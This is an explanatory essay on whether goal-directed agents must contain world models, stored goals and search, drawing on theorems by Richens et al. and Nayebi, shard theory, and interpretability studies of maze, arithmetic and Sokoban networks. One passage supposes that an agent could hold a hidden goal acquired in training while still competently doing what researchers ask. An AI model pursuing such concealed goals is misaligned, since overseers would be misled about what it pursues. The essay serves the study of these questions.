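Researchers have proved more about an agent's world model than about any other part of it. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the best controller of a system follows a deterministic rule, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. The theorem's proponents interpret this rule as a model and conclude that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. But the rule could be to do the same thing in every state.

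Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a more informative result. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, such as the possible positions of a mouse on a grid. The agent always observes the complete state. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. They define a world model as these transition probabilities.

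The agent in the theorem is a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. An assistant that follows instructions is one, but the cheese-seeking maze network isn't, since it has no input for a goal. A goal can be a single condition, such as eventually reaching a certain square, or a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals. An either-or goal offers alternative sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any of them. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer.

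The *failure rate*, δ, is the largest fraction by which the agent may fall short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves some goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 percent of the time. This bound must hold for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of them. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

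Suppose one square of the grid is slippery, so moving right from it works only with probability P. A researcher who can't look inside the agent can still find P by giving it either-or goals. The agent has to return to the slippery square and try to move right ten times. With its first move, it must commit to succeeding either at most r times or more than r times, for instance by going up for "at most r" and down for "more than r". It achieves the goal only if the result matches that choice. It can't influence how often it slips, so its best option is to pick the likelier outcome.

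The researcher repeats this for every r from 0 to 10. If P is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65 percent, and the chance of more than seven is 38 percent. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7 onward. From this switch, the researcher can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more trials narrow the range. The estimate is less precise for an imperfect agent. With δ = 0.5, it could choose wrongly at r = 6 or r = 7, where the two options have fairly similar probabilities, but not at r = 5 or r = 8, where one is more than five times as likely as the other.

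By doing the same for every state and action, the researcher obtains an estimate P̂ of each transition probability. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is never greater than this:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each trial adds two subgoals, one for making the attempt and one for its result, and the opening move adds another. Ten trials therefore make a goal of depth 21. For P = 0.5, the bound gives:

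| Depth n | Trials | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could may reveal as much about P as a perfect agent does, if it maintains that success rate on goals about ten times as deep.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, a perfect agent facing 25 trials always bets on "at most r", even for r = 0, because the event will probably not happen in any of them. It would make the same choices if the event were impossible, so an agent can be very competent at goals of this depth without distinguishing a probability of 0.01 from zero.

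Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the method doesn't require competence at every goal, at least in a very small environment.

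### Why short-sighted agents reveal so little

For goals of depth 1, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no guarantee. To find out whether this was only a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues examined *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their next action. They proved that no method can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is perfect.

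Suppose the mouse's goal is to be on the square to its right one step from now. A perfect myopic agent moves right if that is the most likely way to get there, whether moving right works 90 percent of the time and the next best action 20 percent, or the figures are 30 percent and 29 percent. The agent only has to rank its actions, and a ranking is compatible with almost any value for each probability. The deeper goals are informative because the agent has to compare the probability with a threshold that the researcher can vary.

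An agent that pursues one fixed goal also reveals less than an agent that can pursue many, even if its goal is far in the future. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information about the environment is contained in a policy that is optimal for a single reward. If all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the number of bits is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, that is 50 bits, exactly enough to record one move for each square. A table with 25 entries therefore contains all the information the result requires. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form an internal model must take.

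### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

The 2025 theorem is about deterministic agents that observe the full state of their environment. Real agents often choose at random among several actions and rarely observe the full state.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. For random policies, the failure rate must be below 0.5. An agent could toss a fair coin to decide between "at most r" and "more than r", and then do its best. One of the two has to come true, so the agent succeeds half the time whatever P is. No agent succeeds more than 100 percent of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals is never above 0.5, yet its choices contain no information about P. An agent with a failure rate below 0.5 has to favor the likelier alternative whenever the gap between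 the two probabilities is large enough. The guarantee is also looser. With 25 trials, P = 0.5 and no failures beyond the unavoidable ones, the largest possible error rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows random policies and requires competence only on average. It measures competence by *regret*, the proportion by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. An agent can fail some goals completely if its average regret over the whole set of test goals is low. Because this requirement is weaker, the estimates are accurate only on average over all transitions, and any single one may be far off. Deeper goals also can't compensate for poor performance the way they can in the 2025 theorem, because Nayebi's error bound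 includes a term at least as large as the average regret, however many trials there are.

Hidden states are a harder problem, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi therefore asks what an agent must be able to predict about its future *observations*. Each test pairs a fixed series of actions with an event that may follow, such as walking forward three steps and then smelling cheese. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, and the same actions then take place regardless of the bet.

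An agent with low average regret on such bets must usually bet correctly when the odds are clearly on one side. But a researcher can't tell from these bets what probability the agent assigns to an outcome, because it will bet on the cheese whether that probability is 60 percent or 90 percent. Nayebi proved that even perfect betting is not enough, in general, to recover the probabilities. A researcher can recover them by also offering the agent lotteries with different known chances of winning and recording which ones it prefers to a bet on the event. With zero regret and ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

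### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi also proved a theorem about memory. Suppose a mouse passes a light that is equally likely to be green or red, then comes to a junction that looks the same in both cases. The chance of food on the left is 90 percent after a green light and 10 percent after a red one. The mouse has to bet on whether turning left will lead to food.

If the agent's memory is in the same state after a green light as after a red one, its bets can't depend on the color, so on average it wins half of them. An agent that remembers the color wins 90 percent. The forgetful agent's regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. If only a quarter of the test cases are like this and the rest cause no regret, its average regret is about 0.11. An agent with lower average regret must have a memory that differs between green and red in at least some of these cases. The theorem depends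 on the tests having enough cases in which the same observation calls for opposite and fairly confident bets.

This goes further than the 2025 theorem because it concerns the agent's state at a particular moment. The junction looks the same after either light, so the agent can bet differently only if it has retained something from earlier. The theorem would rule out a network that responded only to the current picture.

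But Nayebi defines memory very broadly, as anything computed from the past that is sufficient to determine the agent's choices. This includes a complete recording of the past, which a language model already has if it receives the entire conversation as input. The theorem doesn't require the model to summarize the conversation or form anything like a belief about the world before it needs to answer.

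Nayebi's result on modularity has a similar limitation. If the tests fall into separate groups, such as questions about food and questions about rain, an agent with low regret must remember the distinctions that matter in each group. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but the proof doesn't require the agent to store each group's distinctions in a separate part. A memory with four possible states could record both the color of the light and whether it was raining, and every later computation could use the two facts together. So the result doesn't show that agents contain parts that exchange little information, which is what Wentworth wanted to show.

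Another result is that if two agents do equally well on the same tests, with almost no regret, and neither remembers more than the tests require, the state of each agent's memory determines the state of the other's. Trained networks may well violate the assumption that they remember nothing extra. The theorems support the claim that an agent's memory must preserve certain differences between its possible pasts. Nayebi goes beyond the theorems in suggesting that capable systems will tend to develop specialized modules and lasting internal variables that resemble emotional states.

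### A model in the policy and a model in the network

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. To estimate one transition probability for the slippery square, the researcher had to set eleven goals and find where the agent's answers changed. If the agent had looked up each answer in a different entry of an enormous table, the researcher would have recovered P just as well, even though the agent never calculated or consulted it. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) makes the same point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment. That theorem does not establish how the agent represents the recovered model internally, or whether it does so at all.

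Richens and colleagues also write that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because the activations determine the policy. This is true only of the activations for many goals taken together. When a network receives one goal, its activations need to determine only one action. Comparing its actions across many goals reveals the transition probabilities, so they need not all be present in the activations at any one time. Researchers have to examine a network's internals, as they have done with the Sokoban-playing network, to find out whether it holds a transition model in an identifiable place and plans with it.

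The recovered model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent "believes". Richens and colleagues mention a variant in which the agent performs well according to its own world model, and the same method recovers that model. But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model.

The theorem can't show that an agent stores a goal, because the researcher supplies the goals. For an assistant, the supplied goal would be the user's instruction, and the theorem doesn't cover any other goal the assistant may have acquired in training. An agent with a hidden goal of its own would still satisfy the theorem's conditions if it competently did what the researcher asked.

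The theorem also doesn't show that the agent searches. It does support the argument from diversity, because an agent that can achieve so many different goals must contain, in some form, the information about its environment that a planner would need. Together with the argument from compactness, that is a reason to suspect search, but the theorem doesn't assume any limit on the network's size. Nayebi's tests with hidden states give even less reason to infer search, because the agent in them only bets on what will happen and doesn't choose what to do. A system that only makes predictions could therefore get a perfect score.

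Richens and colleagues need to know an agent's goal to recover its world model. Levine notes that behavior can't identify both the goal and the world model without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two produce the same behavior. The same is true of a goal and a planner, since a mouse that always avoids the cheese could be planning well to stay away from it or planning as badly as possible to reach it.

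## Goal pursuit by heuristics and shards

A theorem whose conclusion does not include search or stored goals is compatible with systems that reach goals without them. Some researchers have described how such a system could work, and some argue that trained networks already work this way.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an early account in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He designed a mobile robot as a stack of layers that each linked sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer steered away from nearby objects, the next made the robot wander, and a third headed for distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and no central program held a map or chose among goals. Brooks thought that the purpose an observer saw in the robot was a pattern in how the layers interacted. This explanation fits the two lower layers best. The third layer had to keep track of where the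 robot was heading while it got around obstacles, so even this robot stored something like a temporary goal.

### How reinforcement builds shards

Brooks built the layers by hand. According to shard theory, which the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, reinforcement learning produces something similar without a designer. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts.

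Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that learns to like juice. At first, the baby gets a juice pouch to its mouth more or less by luck. The taste of sugar activates reward circuitry in its brain, which strengthens the processes that led to its last few movements. Those processes were responding to a particular situation, such as a pouch within reach, so the baby becomes more likely to grab a pouch in similar situations. Later rewards can extend the behavior to a pouch behind the baby or across the room.

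The baby is also learning a world model, and Pope and Turner expect most shards to come to respond to things in that model. The juice shard, for example, comes to respond to juice rather than the taste of sugar or reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without becoming part of it.

Several shards are usually active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. The juice shard favors plans expected to end with juice, while another shard might favor plans that keep an adult nearby. Reinforcement also shapes how a shard bids. If remembering juice has tended to lead to plans for getting juice, the juice shard will tend to bring up that memory. Pope and Turner don't specify how a system adds up the bids.

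Two shards can look like one steady goal until a distribution shift makes them favor different moves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a corner shard in the cheese maze adds 2 points to any move toward the top-right corner. A cheese shard adds 3 points to a move toward the cheese if the cheese is close, and 1 point if it is far away. Each extra point makes a move about 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternatives. In training, the cheese is always near the corner, so once the mouse gets close, both shards usually favor the same move. That move gets 5 points, and the mouse chooses it over a move with no points 99 percent of the time. If someone then moves the cheese so that the shards favor different moves, the mouse goes toward the cheese 73 percent of the time when the cheese is close and 27 percent when it is far away.

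### One place, many places or nowhere

Even if a network has no single overall goal, it may still represent the things it pursues. There are three possibilities for any one of them:

- The network represents the goal in one place. A researcher who found that place could redirect the network with one edit, much as a driver enters a new destination in a navigation program.
- The network represents the goal in many places. A single edit would then have only a partial effect, and editing several places would work better.
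- The network doesn't represent the goal at all. If the mouse only has a habit of moving up and to the right, a researcher who wanted to send it to another corner would have to change the rules it follows.

A network could represent one goal in many places and pursue another without representing it.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Turner supervised the study of the cheese-seeking maze network, partly to find out whether a real network has several goals that depend on context. Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the mouse would take the path to the cheese or the path to the corner at the square where the two split. They used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese. A statistical model based on these distances predicted the choice correctly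 in 82.4 percent of new mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

The straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese is the most interesting of the three, because a planner whose goal is to reach the cheese quickly should respond only to the number of steps. Cheese on the other side of a wall can be very close in a straight line but many steps away. Mini and colleagues therefore took the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates cheese-seeking, much as a shard would. The evidence for this is thin, though. Without that distance, the model's accuracy fell only to 81.7 percent. They also analyzed 13 networks trained with the cheese placed in regions of different sizes, and the effect was absent or reversed in four of them.

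They then examined the network's layer with 128 grids of activations, which they call channels. In 11 of the channels, the high values appeared at the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the splitting point changed in 11 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

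When Mini and colleagues raised a single activation in channel 55, out of the 32,768 activations, to a high value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. It was harder to send the mouse to places far from the path between its starting point and the top-right corner.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues calculated the probability of the right move at each step of the direct route to a target, averaged so that long and short routes were comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because the probabilities multiply, a mouse with the average probability at every step of a ten-step route would have a 1.3 percent chance of going straight to the target with the first edit and a 2.6 percent chance with the second. Putting real cheese on the target square worked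 better than either edit, so they concluded that the network has further ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found. Part of the gap may instead arise because a crude edit probably doesn't resemble the activations that real cheese produces.

These results suggest that the network represents the cheese in many places, but it is less clear that it represents the cheese *as a goal*. In another experiment, the team measured how the activations differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference as the mouse moved. The mouse often behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding an extra copy of the difference did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. The activations therefore seem to record where the cheese is, not how strongly the mouse pursues it. Editing them changes where the mouse goes, but the mouse may still be pursuing cheese that the network represents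 in the wrong place.

The team found no similar channels for the corner, but they did find a pattern of activations that drew the mouse further into the corner when added. Subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. The network might represent the corner in some form, or it might mostly have a habit of moving up and to the right. When the team added the corner pattern and subtracted the cheese pattern at the same time, both changes had their usual effects, as one would expect if two fairly separate influences guide the mouse.

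The study did not test whether the network compares routes. Its mazes had no loops, so the mouse had only one direct route from the start to each square and could not show planning by choosing the shorter of two.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Shard theory implies that a network's training history should affect what it pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this by training new networks to steer an agent through a maze to an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the networks again with another object. Afterwards, they put each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs of objects, and half of the objects had a color or shape that was new to the agents.

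After the second stage of training, the agents still favored features of their first goal, even features that the second goal didn't have. But their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. An observer might easily take such consistency as a sign that the agent has one overall objective.

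Brown and Young predicted these preferences with a much simpler model than the networks. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, all values start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If a second stage then uses a black cross, cross already provides 2 of the 4 points, and the other 2 are split equally, which raises cross to 3 and black to 1. The agent now values a red ring at 2 and a black ring at 1. When it reaches one of the two rings, it should choose the red one 73 percent of the time, although it was last trained on a black object. If the two stages are reversed, it should choose the black ring 73 percent of the time.

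In the real networks, some features were easier to learn than others. Shape generally mattered more than color, and the diagonal cross was the most influential shape. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' preferences almost as well, so the order mattered less overall than the example suggests.

The model shows how consistent preferences can come from separate learned attractions, none of which is an overall goal. But it describes only behavior, and Brown and Young did not look for the attractions inside the networks, so a network might instead store its ranking in a single place. They also trained each agent only once, so chance could have affected individual results.

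### Arithmetic and Othello with many rules

Studies of networks that do arithmetic provide more direct evidence about bundles of heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models had neither memorized the answers nor learned a general procedure like the one children learn at school.

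The researchers replaced the activations of individual neurons with those from a different problem and checked how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (about 1.5 percent of the layer) were enough to explain most of the model's performance on a given operation. They matched 91 percent of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range.

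A few such rules can together pick out one number. Suppose one favors answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those that end in 8. Each favors many wrong answers, but only 158 fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because other rules also favored the right answer. The team also studied published copies of Pythia 6.9B from different stages of training. At every stage they examined, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign that the model had started with a different method and replaced it later.

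The model's mistakes also point to heuristics. A school procedure always gives the right answer if each step is correct. Llama 3 8B got some problems wrong even when many of its rules applied, because their combined effect didn't favor the right answer strongly enough. However, the researchers chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognize. The models also handled numbers up to a certain size as single units, which makes a digit-by-digit procedure hard to use. They had to answer immediately, so the results provide little evidence about how a model works through a long calculation in writing.

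Nikankin and colleagues mention a similar finding about a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers who examined the network in 2024 found that it worked out the position of the pieces by combining many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. They couldn't rule out that it had also learned one compact algorithm.

A collection of simple parts can carry out an exact algorithm. A computer chip multiplies numbers using logic gates, none of which can multiply them alone. So finding simple rules in individual neurons doesn't show that the network lacks a general method. The pattern of its mistakes is better evidence of whether it has one. Neither study was about goal pursuit. The Othello network, for example, learned to make legal moves rather than to win.

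### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

A 2026 proposal on an AI safety forum applied this idea to entire language models. In 2019, its author had expected systems as capable as those of 2026 to be ruthless optimizers, and wanted to explain why they didn't seem to be. The author suggested that a language model is like a gigantic lookup table that contains small circuits instead of ready-made answers.

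A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its number of layers limits how many steps it can compute in sequence for each token, so each circuit has to be shallow. But a model can hold far more circuits than it has neurons, because circuits can share neurons, which is called superposition. For each token, a quick matching process would select suitable circuits, and the output of one could become the input of another. As in amortized optimization, most of the optimizing would have happened during training. The author thought this fit how models often seem to tackle hard problems, by trying one strategy after another without using the details of a failure to form a better plan.

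Critics accepted much of this description but not the conclusions. Some pointed out that people also rely on shallow habits and have a small short-term memory, yet can still plan. The author had suggested that a model can carry forward only about ten bits with each token it writes, but critics replied that it can also use the internal states it computed for earlier tokens, which hold much more. The most serious objection is that enough shallow circuits, connected in the right way, can run almost any program, including a planner. The author admitted not having worked out what happens when a model chains many circuits together by reasoning in writing.

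*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished essay, makes the related behavioral claim that a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. The essay's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. A person might play chess a little better than chmess, but under the theory a language model would play chess far better. A model could still do an unusual task by splitting it into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and then naming the capital of Bolivia. But the theory has no measure of similarity, so its defenders can always explain a surprising success by saying that something in the training data was similar enough.

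*Against LLM Reductionism* objects that calling a language model "just" a lookup table suggests it can only repeat what it has memorized. There is evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world similar to our own. The proposal about shallow circuits is compatible with this evidence, because a table of circuits can compute answers that were never in the training data. But the comparison with a table explains less as the circuits become more general.

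### Goal reductionism

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject *goal realism*, the view that a system has a true goal beyond its tendencies to behave in certain ways. Goal realists often imagine a slot in the system that training could fill with almost any goal. Belrose and Pope defend *goal reductionism*, which holds that a statement like "it wants the cheese" summarizes many more specific tendencies. On this view, someone who knew all of these tendencies would know everything about what the system wants.

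Goal reductionism can't hold for every possible system, since a navigation program has a goal slot. It is more plausible as a claim about what training tends to produce, but that claim needs evidence from real networks. The maze network doesn't fully fit either view. Researchers could redirect the mouse by editing a specific state, as they could with a goal slot, but no single edit gave them full control. The 11 channels stand for cheese only because of how the rest of the network uses them, as a reductionist could point out, but this doesn't make them less useful for predicting or changing where the mouse goes.

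### Shards that plan or merge

Shard theory allows for agents that plan. In Pope and Turner's account, shards bid for plans, so something has to produce the plans. Shards may also become able to plan themselves. According to *Shard Theory*, an overview on an AI safety forum, large networks can contain quite intelligent shards, which may be able to negotiate with one another.

An agent of this kind could be an inner optimizer by the 2019 definition, because it searches among plans and ranks them by a criterion, even if the criterion changes from one decision to the next. The disagreement is then mostly about whether the agent has one stable objective. A single shard would itself be an inner agent if it planned, represented its own goal and had enough influence to achieve it.

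Another objection to shard theory is that capable agents may become more unified. Critics argue that as training tasks become more varied, fewer goals can substitute for the reward in all of them. Training would then favor networks that pursue something close to the reward itself. Pope and Turner also expect some unification, because a shard that plans can keep other shards inactive. A person who wants to be healthy can take a route that avoids the candy store, so the craving for candy is neither triggered nor reinforced. In the invented maze example, if the corner shard grew from 2 points to 8, the mouse would choose nearby cheese less than 1 percent of the time and would behave almost exactly like a mouse that had only ever had one goal.

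A third worry is that shard theory could explain anything. Nobody has precisely defined a shard or given a procedure for finding one in a network, so it is easy to invent a new shard for each new behavior. Turner replies that the theory made a successful prediction about the maze network. Before seeing how the mouse behaved with the cheese in new places, Turner predicted that it would tend to go to the top-right region and look for cheese more strongly once it was there.

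A single objective might explain the same behavior. The maze researchers sketched one that gives the mouse value at every step for being near the corner and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. Later gains count for less, and the mouse doesn't consider that reaching the cheese ends the run. Such a mouse would also ignore cheese that was too far out of its way. The researchers doubted that this objective would match the data in detail. The objective doesn't explain why the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese would matter when the number of steps is the same, but the evidence for that effect is weak.

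### Where the predictions differ

The clearest contrast is between a bundle of shards with no shared planner and an inner optimizer with one stable objective:

| Test | Bundle of shards | Inner optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the cheese closer in a straight line, but keep the number of steps the same | The mouse may switch from the corner to the cheese | The mouse's choice stays the same |
| Show the whole maze from the start, with the cheese near the route to the corner | The mouse may set off for the corner and turn aside when it gets close to the cheese, even if this makes the trip longer | The mouse takes an efficient route to whatever it values most from the start |
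| Switch off the components that support one pursuit | Other pursuits continue much as before | Damage to the objective or the search affects everything the mouse does |
| Retrain the network in one kind of situation | Behavior changes mainly in similar situations | If the objective changes, behavior changes wherever that objective matters |

The last test also applies to language models, where the narrow effects of character training may be an example of the pattern shard theory predicts. None of the tests is decisive alone. An optimizer with a poor world model might also misjudge distances and turn aside, and if a shard is active in nearly every context, retraining would have broad effects.

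If the shards share a planner, as Pope and Turner's account allows, evidence of planning can't distinguish them from an inner optimizer with a single goal. The network that plays Sokoban, for instance, could plan its moves and still have several goals that compete for control of the planner. To tell the difference, researchers would have to find out whether the network chooses plans by the same criterion when the context changes.

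## Game-playing networks examined from the inside

The most thorough test so far of whether an inner optimizer can be inferred from goal-directed behavior comes from a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In 2019, researchers concluded from its play that it was planning. Others later examined its internals and worked out much of how it chooses its moves.

In Sokoban, a warehouse worker has to push boxes onto target squares. The worker can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies are 10-by-10 grids with four boxes, four targets and walls around the edge.

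### Planning inferred from play

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels, rewarding it for placing boxes and finishing levels and penalizing it slightly for every step. They gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure. The network's three main layers run three times for each move, and its activations carry over from one move to the next.

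"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) took what it called a "behaviourist approach" to planning and tested what the network could do instead of how it worked. It argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think.

The network passed all three tests. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5 percent. When it was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. To test whether extra thinking time helped, the team blocked the worker's first few moves, so that the network processed the same picture several times. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by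 about 5 percent but didn't improve the results of a simpler recurrent network.

Guez and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an approximate planning algorithm suited to the game. Its improvement with more thinking time is good evidence against a lookup table, which would not improve by running longer. It is weaker evidence of search, because any method that works in stages can benefit from more of them. Dead-end filling, for example, benefits from more stages but never compares routes.

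### Reading plans with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. To count as a planner, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. For each square of the board, they trained probes on the network's activations to predict the direction from which the worker would next step onto the square and the direction in which the worker would next push a box off it.

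To check that the probes weren't working out the plans themselves, the researchers trained similar probes on the network's input. These did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed the plans. When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded plans matched the worker's later moves more closely when the network had extra computing time.

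Next, they tried to change the network's plans by editing its activations. They built 200 levels in which the worker could take either a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. The edits marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the way to go. The worker took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of levels, depending on which layer they edited, and the box did in 56 to 81 percent. Random edits of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which a blocked or inferior route gave way to a better one.

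Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found similar plans. Their probe could predict at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead. Early in a level, the worker sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles, the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar times in other levels. When they made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Circling apparently gives the network time to extend its plan before a push that it can't undo. An observer who assumed only that the worker was trying to finish quickly would not have predicted the circling.

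Yet the same study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. It defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues had found a plan, but no sign that the network held several at once. They had also found no activations that recorded how good a plan was. Moreover, the levels on which the network needed more thinking time were not those in which a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions.

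### How the network builds a route

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues turned from probes to the network's channels and weights. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation for every square of the board. The team inspected every channel and named the 59 that record routes *path channels*. Some of these represent a single direction of movement, either of a box or of the worker, and others combine several directions. If the "box right" channel is high at a square, the worker will push a box on that square to the right.

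The network starts building a route from both ends. The weights that process the picture raise the activations of the path channels near boxes, the worker and targets. For example, they raise the "box right" channel on the square to the left of a target, because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target.

The routes then grow through weights that the researchers named *plan extension kernels*. Some of these copy a high "box right" activation one square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box, and others copy it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Routes can also turn corners, because some weights pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. These weights are weaker than the ones for going straight, so routes tend to turn only when something is in the way. The kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode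 where a box ends up after a push.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which stops a route from growing through them. The extension weights also spread negative activation, which allows the network to backtrack. If a route runs into a dead end, the negative activation travels back along it and weakens it square by square. Once the route is weak enough at an earlier junction, another route from there can take over.

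Finally, the network selects one route when there are several. At each square, the channels for different directions inhibit one another, so a slightly stronger direction soon suppresses the rest. This mechanism, which the team call *winner-takes-all*, acts on the channels that represent roughly the next ten steps. Separate long-term channels hold later pushes, so the network can plan to move one box right across a square now and another box down across the same square later. Other channels then pick out the worker's next move from the selected route.

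The researchers observed backtracking on a 20-by-20 board. A route growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and hit another wall. Negative activation then spread back toward the junction, and a route in the other direction grew until it met the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the dead end to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this test in 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Making that square positive prevented the weakening in 85 percent of cases in long-term channels and 49 percent in short-term ones. Short-term channels also carry negative activation for other reasons, including competition between directions.

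The researchers tested winner-takes-all selection in a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Normally one route disappeared within two steps. When they removed the weights connecting the channels for the two directions, both routes remained active.

### What happened when researchers changed the plan

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, so the network had to recompute it from the current picture. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the stored state of the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent. The network also solved many levels with all its stored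 routes erased, apparently using only what it computes afresh at each move.

The team then edited channels directly to make the worker make a different move from the one the network would have chosen. An edit counted as a success if it could produce at least one of the alternative moves.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |
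| Channels that mark the next move at the worker's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the worker | 53.2% |
| Activations found by the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations found by the 2024 worker probe | 20.7% |

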